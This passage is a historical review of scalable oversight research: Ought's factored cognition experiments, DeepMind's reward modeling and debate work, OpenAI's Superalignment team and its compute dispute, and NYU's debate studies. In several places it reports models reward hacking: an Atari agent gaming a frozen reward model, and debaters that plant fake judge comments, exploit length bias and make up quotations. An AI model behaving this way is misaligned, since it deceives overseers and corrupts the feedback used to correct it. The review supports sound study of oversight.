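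Splitting up the work caused some of the mistakes. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would realize that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered through the text and wouldn't fit into a short rebuttal. Ought suggested letting rebutters explain themselves and building larger trees, but had tried neither.

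### The case against problem factorization

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several startups, published a deliberately one-sided attack on factored cognition. He called amplification's tree of helpers an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at dividing up intellectual work. In his example, a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract together will usually do worse than an owner who knows the law, and people have not solved this problem despite centuries of commercial incentive. He also argued that amplification would need nearly every problem to be divisible, since one subproblem that can't be divided can spoil the whole solution.

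He cited Relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the puzzle alone. Goldhaber and Evans also describe messy notes, but they report a puzzle on which players quickly built on one another's work.

Before anyone played Relay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected it to go badly and guessed that one of the puzzles would take more than 250 person-hours. He still thought Wentworth's comparison was misleading, because copies of one AI system could share a goal, while office workers have aims of their own. The copies could also follow an elaborate working procedure that developers had to design only once. And after a hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the tree would represent $2^{100}$ agents, far more than any human organization has.

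Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but said that if so much depended on them, researchers should already be testing them on people. He didn't think size would help, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also didn't think shared goals were enough. A helper deep in the tree might pass up a striking but false claim, saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know it. If the message is persuasive, each honest helper passes it on, and a larger tree produces more such messages competing for attention. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, replied that economists trace most of the waste in organizations to conflicting interests, which copies of one person might not have.

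Another reader described engineering projects where the best fix for a laser problem was to change the algorithm, which someone assigned only the laser would be unlikely to think of. The film-review experiment had run into a small version of the same difficulty.

Ought's leaders mostly discussed how people should conduct the argument. Stuhlmüller complained that one-sided rants leave other people to correct the errors. Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer (posting as jungofthewon), thought people could trade real-world examples forever, and asked how the field could get better at learning from results.

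### From experiments to Elicit

By then Ought had long since stopped running experiments with human participants. It finished its factored evaluation work at the end of 2019 and published a report in January 2020 with a long list of improvements for next time. Wei Dai later commented under the announcement, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), to ask what had happened, since the results did not seem very conclusive.

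Ought's factored cognition experiments were too inconclusive to count as a failure. They never got as far as Stuhlmüller's textbook problem, and the largest trees didn't finish. The experiments were slow, but Stuhlmüller defended keeping them small while the design was still changing from week to week. By October 2019 more than 60 participants were putting in over 150 hours a week, so Ought had plenty of participants, but people who could design the experiments were harder to find. In 2018 Ought had considered about 70 candidates before hiring one research engineer.

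Ought had planned to build a product from early on. At the end of 2018 it admitted that it had been unclear about how much it was a research lab and how much it was aiming at a product, and in 2019 it said it would eventually build a platform for answering open-ended questions. The human experiments stopped several months before GPT-3 came out, so better language models can't explain why they stopped, though they do explain what Ought built next. The slowness of the experiments better explains why they stopped, and the attraction of a product better explains why Ought didn't return to them.

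Ought's product, Elicit, began as a tool for forecasters to record and share their predictions. Ought (2020) called forecasting a proving ground for delegating thinking to machines, and expected that beating human forecasters would probably require factored cognition or debate. But the hard part of many forecasts turned out to be the research behind them. In December 2020, Byun invited people to try a research assistant built on GPT-3 (*Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*), and over the next year or so Elicit became a tool for reviewing scientific literature.

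Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, from April 2022, gives a safety argument for supervising each step of an AI system's reasoning instead of training it on results. For example, developers could train an AI business adviser on the returns from its decisions, so that it learns whatever looks good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, approves beforehand. Ought preferred the second method because it works where results take decades to arrive, as in long-range forecasting, and gives a powerful system less opportunity to game the measure of success.

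Elicit applied factored cognition to questions such as whether a trial used a placebo, by giving language models small steps that people could inspect. Stuhlmüller called it "the natural continuation" of the human experiments. Elicit used the same method, but splitting up a literature review is a much easier test than the textbook problem. Even there, he said the models misrepresented their sources about 10% of the time, which he called unacceptable. Ought kept publishing tools for this work until September 2022, when it released a programming library and a tutorial on factored cognition.

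In September 2023 Ought spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. Ought sold the new company the intellectual property, transferred most of its staff to it, and kept an equity stake. Three independent directors, Christiano, Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, decided to sell. They argued that a company could raise money and grow in a way that would serve Ought's mission. Elicit raised $9 million.

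Stuhlmüller now runs Elicit. According to his Foresight Institute profile, the company focuses on the life sciences, where it helps researchers and analysts weigh evidence for high-stakes decisions. The profile mentions Ought only as earlier work. At the time of the sale, the directors expected Ought to do very little for several years, and said it might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors.

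## DeepMind's teams, 2018–2026

While OpenAI and Ought tested how well people could debate or split up problems, DeepMind worked on the reward model, the part of training that turns human feedback into a score. In November 2018 Jan Leike and five co-authors, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, published the agenda that introduced recursive reward modeling. In their approach, the reward model learns what an AI agent should achieve, and the agent works out how to achieve it.

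Safety researchers had already listed many ways a badly specified goal can go wrong, such as an agent resisting being switched off or cheating when nobody is watching. Leike and colleagues hoped that one good reward model would address all of these problems by giving such behavior low scores. They also wanted the method to keep working on superhuman agents and to add so little overhead that nobody would be tempted to skip it. They cautioned that success was not guaranteed and that the agenda was not a finished plan.

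Leike and colleagues' agenda assumes that a reward model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. They concede that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, so they propose asking for an explanation too, which is typically easier to check than to write. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates later produced explanations that neither debater could check.

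In recursive reward modeling, the user might forget to have a helper check something important. To catch such omissions, the agenda suggests having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal misses.

Reward hacking, in which an agent exploits loopholes in its reward, was a more serious worry. In an earlier experiment with Atari games, researchers had trained a reward model, frozen it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score plummeted. Leike and colleagues called this possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling. They suggested that people keep giving feedback during training to close loopholes as the agent found them.

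Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021. His reasons are less well documented than those Irving later gave for leaving DeepMind. Recursive reward modeling doesn't appear in DeepMind's 2022 description of its alignment teams, so DeepMind seems to have dropped the method after he left.

### The Scalable Alignment team

Irving, who had joined DeepMind by the end of 2020, led its Scalable Alignment Team. The team's job was to make AI systems do what people want "even when it is difficult for humans to know what that is". In May 2022 DeepMind was hiring for this team and for a separate Alignment Team. The Alignment Team ran many small projects and used abstract arguments to judge whether an idea could scale, while Scalable Alignment tried the most promising ideas on the strongest models available.

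According to the hiring post, the team wanted cognitive scientists to run experiments with people, much as Irving and Askell had recommended in 2019. The post gives no headcount.

The team summed up its approach as making AI critique itself, with debate as one example. A model might invent its critique or explanation after making a decision for other reasons, so the team also wanted to tie explanations to the model's real reasoning. People could not simply read all of that reasoning, because it might fill terabytes. To find rare failures, the team planned to attack its own models, a practice known as red teaming.

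Up to 2022, most of the published work was about the safety of language models rather than debate. The post lists nine papers as examples. Two are about debate, and Irving wrote both at OpenAI. The other seven cover the risks of language models, how to build them, and how to make them safer. One describes GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations from sources. Later in 2022, DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback to follow explicit rules and cite evidence.

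A quotation helps a person check a claim, but GopherCite had no opponent to point out what the quotation left out. DeepMind called its recent safety papers steps toward debate and related methods. Starting with these steps made sense because Irving had said in 2019 that language models could not yet hold general debates. But four years after the original debate proposal, its lead author's team had not published a debate experiment of its own.

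### Doubly-efficient debate

The team's main contribution to debate was a theory paper that Irving wrote with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras in November 2023. Under the original theorem, an honest debater can win but might need an exponentially long computation to do so.

In the prime-counting game, repeatedly halving a range that runs up to a hundred-digit number leaves a single number after only about 330 rounds, which a judge could just about manage. But Alice has to know how many primes there are in the whole range and in each half that comes up, and no computer can count that many. With real debaters, the liar might therefore have the advantage.

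Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debate protocols they call doubly efficient, because the protocols limit the work of both the honest debater and the human judge. If solving the problem takes $T$ steps, the honest debater can win with on the order of $T \log T$ steps, however long the dishonest debater computes. In the simplest version, the number of human judgments is fixed regardless of the solution's length.

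In that version, one debater writes out every step of the solution, the other names one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The critic wins if the step is wrong and loses if it is correct, so a dishonest critic can't win against a solution with no errors. An AI system could draft a long contract this way while a human rater reads only a few sentences of it.

But people don't always agree, so a second version allows for uncertain judgments. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The system leaves one study out, estimating a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the system wins if roughly three-quarters of them see a flaw. For the next step, the debaters pick yes or no at random with the stated probability. Each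 contributes to the random number so that neither can rig it.

This only works if small errors don't add up to a wrong conclusion. Let $M$ be the plan for the review, $x$ the question, and $\mathcal{O}$ the raters. Replace them with slightly different raters $\mathcal{O}'$, whose chance of saying yes to any question differs by at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem requires a number $K$ such that

$$\left|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\right| < K\varepsilon$$

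The left side is the change in the probability that the review concludes "yes". The number of human judgments grows with $K^2$, so for a review with 10,000 steps, $K$ has to be well under 100 for the method to save any human judgments. The constants are also so large that the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step even with $K = 1$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues presumably cared more about showing that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument than about making it small.

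The protocol also assumes that the whole argument can be written out in steps that people could check. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only answers that come with an argument of this kind. The new theorem has the same limit, but the judge no longer has to read the whole argument. A powerful AI system might reach conclusions that no such argument supports, and the obfuscated arguments problem remains for those. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when the debaters predict human judgments only roughly, or when people are reliably wrong about some questions.

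### Irving's departure and the 2024 experiments

Irving joined the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says he thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments needed to know about the risks. He also expected to have more influence there, because technical work close to policy lacked senior people even more than the rest of the field did. And he had grown uneasy about working at an AI company, where safety research can also speed up AI development.

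He still thought that many safety methods could work in principle, given enough time, so his reason for leaving was not that he had given up on them. His account supports more than one explanation for the slow pace, since he says that every part of safety is understaffed but also that researchers have known about many of the unsolved problems for years.

DeepMind's debate work continued after Irving left. Brown-Cohen stayed and later worked on prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol meant to address obfuscated arguments. In July 2024, three months after Irving started his new job, eleven researchers published *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. It tested debate much more broadly than earlier studies had, most of which used a single reading task.

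The researchers used nine tasks with 128 questions each and made about five million calls to language models. Gemini Pro 1.5, then one of Google's strongest models, played the debaters and the consultant. Four models served as judges, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so the debaters' only advantage was greater ability. The last task added images.

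Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. But consultancy is a weak baseline, so the comparison with a judge answering alone matters more.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden from judge | Debate compared with answering alone, same information for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
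| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the article was hidden, most judges did better with a debate, but they did better still when they could read the article. On tasks where judges and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 gained little or nothing from debate. Their results are the most informative for these tasks because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. On the image task, the difference between debate and answering alone was not statistically significant.

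The researchers also tested cases where the AI system argued for its own answer. Gemini Pro 1.5 was right on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the equal-information questions and 71% of the image questions. When it was the only adviser, judges tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. When it had an opponent, they caught many more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. As a result, a single adviser gave higher overall accuracy on the reading questions. In training, though, approving mistakes teaches the system to repeat them, so catching them may be worth some lost accuracy.

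Other results were mildly discouraging. Three rounds of debate worked no better than one. The researchers also had debaters write four arguments and submit the most persuasive one, as a rough stand-in for training, but this didn't help judges either.

However, none of these models had been trained to debate or judge debates. Their developers had trained them to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. The researchers said the next step was to train debaters on the judge's verdicts.

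### Amplified oversight

DeepMind now calls its scalable oversight work amplified oversight. It belongs to the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment Team, which is led by Rohin Shah, who had argued with Wentworth about factored cognition. In August 2024 DeepMind's AGI safety groups had between 30 and 50 people, depending on how one counts, and oversight was only one of their subjects. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertises jobs in all of the team's areas.

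In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say that the oversight group was spending most of its effort on debate experiments, which it had not yet published. The group had also studied how AI can help people check facts. Showing people evidence that an AI system had found helped a lot. When they also saw the system's reasoning and confidence, they could trust it too much, and their accuracy fell.

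Another project, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), limits what an AI system can gain from cheating. Ordinary training can reward an early step for a much later result, so a system can learn to set up a trick several steps in advance. MONA rewards each step only for how good the overseer expects its consequences to be. This removes the incentive to set up such tricks, even ones the overseer would never notice. The approach is close to Ought's idea of supervising the process instead of the outcome.

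Shah and Farquhar write that the whole team now focuses more on getting its work into production. They describe monitors for AI agents inside Google and probes that detect misuse by reading a model's internal activity. They don't mention debate being used in production.

### Training with debate

The first large result from the unpublished experiments came out in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters, as the 2024 paper had proposed. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human one. Four of the eleven authors had also worked on the 2024 paper.

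DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems. The model solves a problem in the role of Alice, then argues in the role of Bob that her solution is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 points and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results. They also kept the judge frozen, although freezing the reward model had proved disastrous in the Atari work.

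Without Bob, the judge again gave Alice higher and higher scores while her accuracy fell. She learned to add comments written as if by the judge or Bob to her solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge kept about the same reliability it had at the start for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with him and 72.6% without him. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain at the peak is small, but with debate her accuracy also stayed there instead of falling. This matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

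Bob also learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long answers. In early trials he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit him to between 50 and 150 words, which also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless something restrains them. They report that Wells and colleagues saw accuracy rise while reward hacking got worse in a similar experiment the same year.

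When the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Irving had suspected in 2019 that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability. But letting Alice reply to Bob brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge, so an extra turn can partly make up for a weaker judge.

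Another test used the correct answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob improved only slowly, even though he could spot errors and quickly became accurate when the researchers trained him to grade solutions himself. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from. More researchers could try more judges, but this difficulty has little to do with people leaving.

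Debate training is also slower and more complicated than ordinary training. Half of each batch goes to training Bob, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. When the answers to mathematics problems are known, a developer would do better to train on them directly. Debate is meant for work without known answers, such as open-ended research, where a persuasive falsehood may be harder to recognize. Kenton and colleagues think the most critical open question is whether their results carry over to such work.

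## OpenAI from the alignment team to Superalignment and after, 2021–2026

Leike joined OpenAI from DeepMind in early 2021, around the time Christiano left. Both men managed the alignment team's first large oversight project, which appeared that September. The team no longer needed people to stand in for AI systems, as they had in the physics debates and Ought's experiments, because GPT-3 could write passable English and OpenAI had trained labelers to grade its writing.

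### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize books without anyone having to read a whole book. Grading a summary of a novel normally requires reading the novel, and they estimated that collecting feedback this way would cost more than 50 times as much per example as their own method. A simple program cut each book into sections. GPT-3 summarized each section, then summarized groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, labelers wrote sample summaries or chose the better of two by the model, and the researchers trained the model on the results. Labelers compared each summary only with the text it condensed, which at higher levels consisted of other summaries.

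Wu and colleagues call the method a version of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They also call it a form of recursive reward modeling, because the lower-level summaries help people judge the higher-level ones. Because the splitting was fixed, they did not have to find useful subquestions, which Ought had struggled to do.

To test the model, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's summaries and the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but on average people did much better. The better human summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with his childhood and then covers his marriage and how politics strained it, while the model's best summary starts with him winning the presidency. A summary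 by a version trained only to imitate people mentions a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

Whole-book summaries scored lower than any of the individual steps behind them, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. If the summary of an early chapter leaves out a marriage, the model can't restore it later, and a labeler who sees only the summaries can't tell that it is missing. More training on the upper levels didn't clearly help. A model trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as one trained on all of it.

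### Teaching a model to find fault

In its next project, the team asked a model to point out mistakes. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a story's narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself and turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". A summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

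Saunders and colleagues trained models on human-written examples to answer questions about a passage, assess whether an answer had a flaw, and describe the flaw. Labelers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had the model's critiques. With this help, they also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead.

The paper traces the idea to amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. In practice it resembled a debate that stops after the first objection. It also resembled the first step of recursive reward modeling, since checking a reported mistake is usually easier than finding one.

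Larger models wrote summaries with flaws that were harder to spot, but they were generally also better at criticizing their own work. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models' ability to explain an answer's flaws catches up with their ability to detect them. They concluded that even large models may detect flaws that they don't put into words. Barnes had the same problem in her debate about the water jets.

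### Four years and a fifth of the computers

In 2022 OpenAI's alignment team had two halves. Leike told Filan (2023), in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that "practical alignment" worked on the company's best models at the time, especially GPT-4, and "scalable alignment" worked on problems that didn't exist yet. After ChatGPT became a hit, the practical work moved to other teams and grew into a project of probably more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. The scalable half became the Superalignment team, which had about 20 people in July 2023.

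That difference in size supports the explanation based on incentives. Leike said that the success of RLHF had made this kind of research more attractive to companies because it made their models more valuable. OpenAI had no comparable product based on critiques or recursive summaries.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, with Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, in charge. Leike said that most of the old alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The team's goal, as stated in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to solve within four years the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as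 a person, then use huge amounts of computing power to run that system on the harder problem of aligning its successors.

Scalable oversight's role in this plan was to provide a training signal for tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Research on generalization would deal with tasks that people can't supervise at all. The team would also automate the search for bad behavior and for signs of problems inside the models, and would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. Leike told Filan that he wanted to try all the known oversight methods and compare them, while other laboratories tended to back particular ones.

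Leike expected the team to have perhaps 30 people by the end of 2023, and probably no more than a hundred in its first four years. He didn't think it would need more, because he hoped AI systems would eventually do 99% or more of the work. The plan was to "turn compute into alignment", so it depended more on chips than on people.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. Leike explained that the total included all the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and everything it had on order, but not later purchases. He thought the promise might be worth more than all other investments in alignment combined, though he wasn't sure the team would need all of it.

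### Strong students with weak teachers

The generalization group's main result came out that December. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when people train a system that is much smarter than they are. Since no such system was available, they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The experiment had three steps:

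1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with mistakes.
2. They trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

If $W$ is the small model's score, $S$ the large model's score after learning from the small one, and $C$ its score after learning from correct answers, then the share of the performance gap it recovers is

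$$\frac{S-W}{C-W}$$

Suppose the small model gets 60% right and the large one could get 90%. If the large one gets 75% after learning from the small one's labels, it has recovered half the gap. If it had copied the small model's answers, mistakes included, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half when a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers (nearly 80%) |
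| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | A chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Roughly 10% | Extra training on the text of the replies, though most of the gap remained |

The last row matters most for training assistants, because RLHF depends on this kind of prediction. Burns and colleagues took the poor result as evidence that ordinary RLHF will probably scale badly to superhuman models. They presented their fixes as proofs of concept, and none worked on every task.

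Debate is meant to improve the supervisor's judgment, while weak-to-strong generalization is meant to work even though that judgment will often be wrong. Suppose the hospital administrator labels hundreds of booking programs as safe or unsafe and misses the clock error every time. In a debate, an opponent would point it out to her. In the weak-to-strong approach, developers would train a strong model on her flawed labels and hope that it learns what she means by "safe". The model has already learned about clock changes, so it might flag the error even though she never did.

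The model doesn't have to explain itself to anyone, which avoids the obfuscated arguments problem. It could also use knowledge that it picked up from patterns and can't put into an argument. But her labels fit another rule, "looks fine to this administrator", even better. If the model learns that rule, it will repeat her mistakes, and checking its answers against her labels won't reveal the problem.

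Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues had the same difficulty at DeepMind when they trained Alice without Bob. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the confidence reward reduced the copying, and larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller ones.

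The real problem may be harder than the experiment in two ways. Future models will have trained on a great deal of human judgment, so they may imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate a small model's errors. The large models in the experiment had also trained on many texts by people who could do the tasks well, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to train on. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, derives bounds on the strong model's errors and concludes that the weak model still has to be good and that too much training on its labels does harm.

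Leike saw the two approaches as complementary. People can inspect only a sample of what an AI system does, even with help, so they need some reason to expect that it behaves the same way the rest of the time. He also suggested training one model with each approach and having the two check each other's answers.

### The compute dispute

The team had in effect lost Sutskever, one of its leaders, by the time the generalization paper appeared. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. In May 2024 he and Leike both resigned, and OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

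In a series of posts explaining his decision, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities, "until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

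Four days after that report, Kahn (2024) published the most detailed account of the shortage, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, based on about half a dozen anonymous sources who knew the team's work. All of them said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller share of the regular budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. One source said this had stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

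Five sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case Sutskever's absence can't fully explain it.

One of Kahn's sources also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the last year. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year period, so on the last reading it could have given the team very little and still have been on schedule.

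OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work. They stressed rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put more effort into testing models under development and less into theoretical work on future ones.

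That summer, in a *Letter to OpenAI* published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, five US senators asked what the company was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). The next day Altman posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported.

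Altman's statement is compatible with Kahn's sources, since the team may have received very little while OpenAI counted other teams' work toward the 20%. In its original announcement, OpenAI promised the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute, which gives Altman some support. Leike had also told Filan that the computing power was promised to his team's effort, "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

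But the 2023 promise was narrower than Altman's version. OpenAI described the safety of current models like ChatGPT as separate, existing work, so computing power spent on making ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests wouldn't count toward the 20%. Under Altman's wording, "safety efforts across the entire company", it would. OpenAI and the team's former members therefore disagree mainly about what the company promised. In its public replies, OpenAI doesn't give the team's actual share, which would be needed to test the sources' account.

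### Who left

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 and resumed his oversight work there. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, took over alignment research at OpenAI but left for Anthropic in August. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists seven other safety researchers who had left by the end of August: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov.

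The departures especially affected the generalization work. At least five of the December 2023 paper's twelve authors had left within nine months, including its first author, Burns, and both heads of the team. Wu, who also left, had worked on the book summaries and the self-critique experiments as well as the generalization paper.

Goldman's wider estimate, which covers more than the Superalignment team, comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher and critic of OpenAI who had quit the company that April. He said that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned toward products. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company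 was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

Superalignment ended while it was still producing results, unlike OpenAI's debate experiments and Ought's sessions with volunteers. This makes it better evidence than either for turnover as a reason research efforts end, though a shortage of chips seems to have come before most of the departures.

### Critics for code, and what came after

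*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), one of those results, appeared shortly after the team was dissolved. The paper credits the work to the "superalignment scalable oversight team" and marks only Leike, among its six authors, as having left OpenAI.

OpenAI's CriticGPT model reviews computer code. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from the folder "/safedir", so ChatGPT wrote code that checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT's critique was that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name, such as "/safedir_old".

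CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its own critiques, whereas the self-critique models of 2022 had learned by imitating critiques that people wrote. A rater may not know what a critique has missed, so McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The contractors checked that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, already knowing one bug that a good critique should mention.

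Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes and more than 80% of the time on code with hidden bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. But CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

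The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers first rated flawless.

This brought scalable oversight closer to the everyday training of a product than the book summaries or self-critiques had. But McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether the critiques lead to a better assistant, because that would have meant collecting the feedback and training the model twice. They used short code samples and didn't study bugs spread over many lines. They call critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling and say they don't know when a second step would make sense. They also suspect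 a single critique may be much weaker than a debate.

OpenAI still does alignment research. On its *Alignment Research Blog*, staff describe LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth examining when they test a model's safety. McAleese and colleagues had similarly used critiques to decide which answers people should check first, and found more real problems that way. But LASER is a tool for evaluating models, which fits the emphasis on testing that Altman and Brockman announced in 2024. In another post, *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, discusses how hard it is to keep increasingly capable AI aligned and calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

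## New York University's debate experiments, 2021–2024

While OpenAI's researchers taught models to write critiques, a group at New York University (NYU) went back to debates between people. Its leader, Samuel Bowman, came to AI safety from language research. He wrote his doctoral thesis on early neural network models for text, and his group studied language models and how to test them.

Irving and Askell had found that good questions for debate experiments are scarce. In December 2021, NYU researchers released QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. People who read a story properly can answer the hardest questions, but most people given only 45 seconds with it get them wrong.

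In *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, Bowman described his alignment group as "still small". He wanted people who could work independently, because he would also be visiting Anthropic. In 2023 the group advertised for at least one postdoc or research scientist to lead projects, mainly on scalable oversight. Funders of its debate work included Schmidt Futures, the US National Science Foundation, Samsung, Apple and Open Philanthropy. When someone proposed a New York hub to find talent for the group and handle its logistics, Bowman replied that his lab was "bottlenecked on things other than talent and outside support for now".

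### Arguments that didn't help

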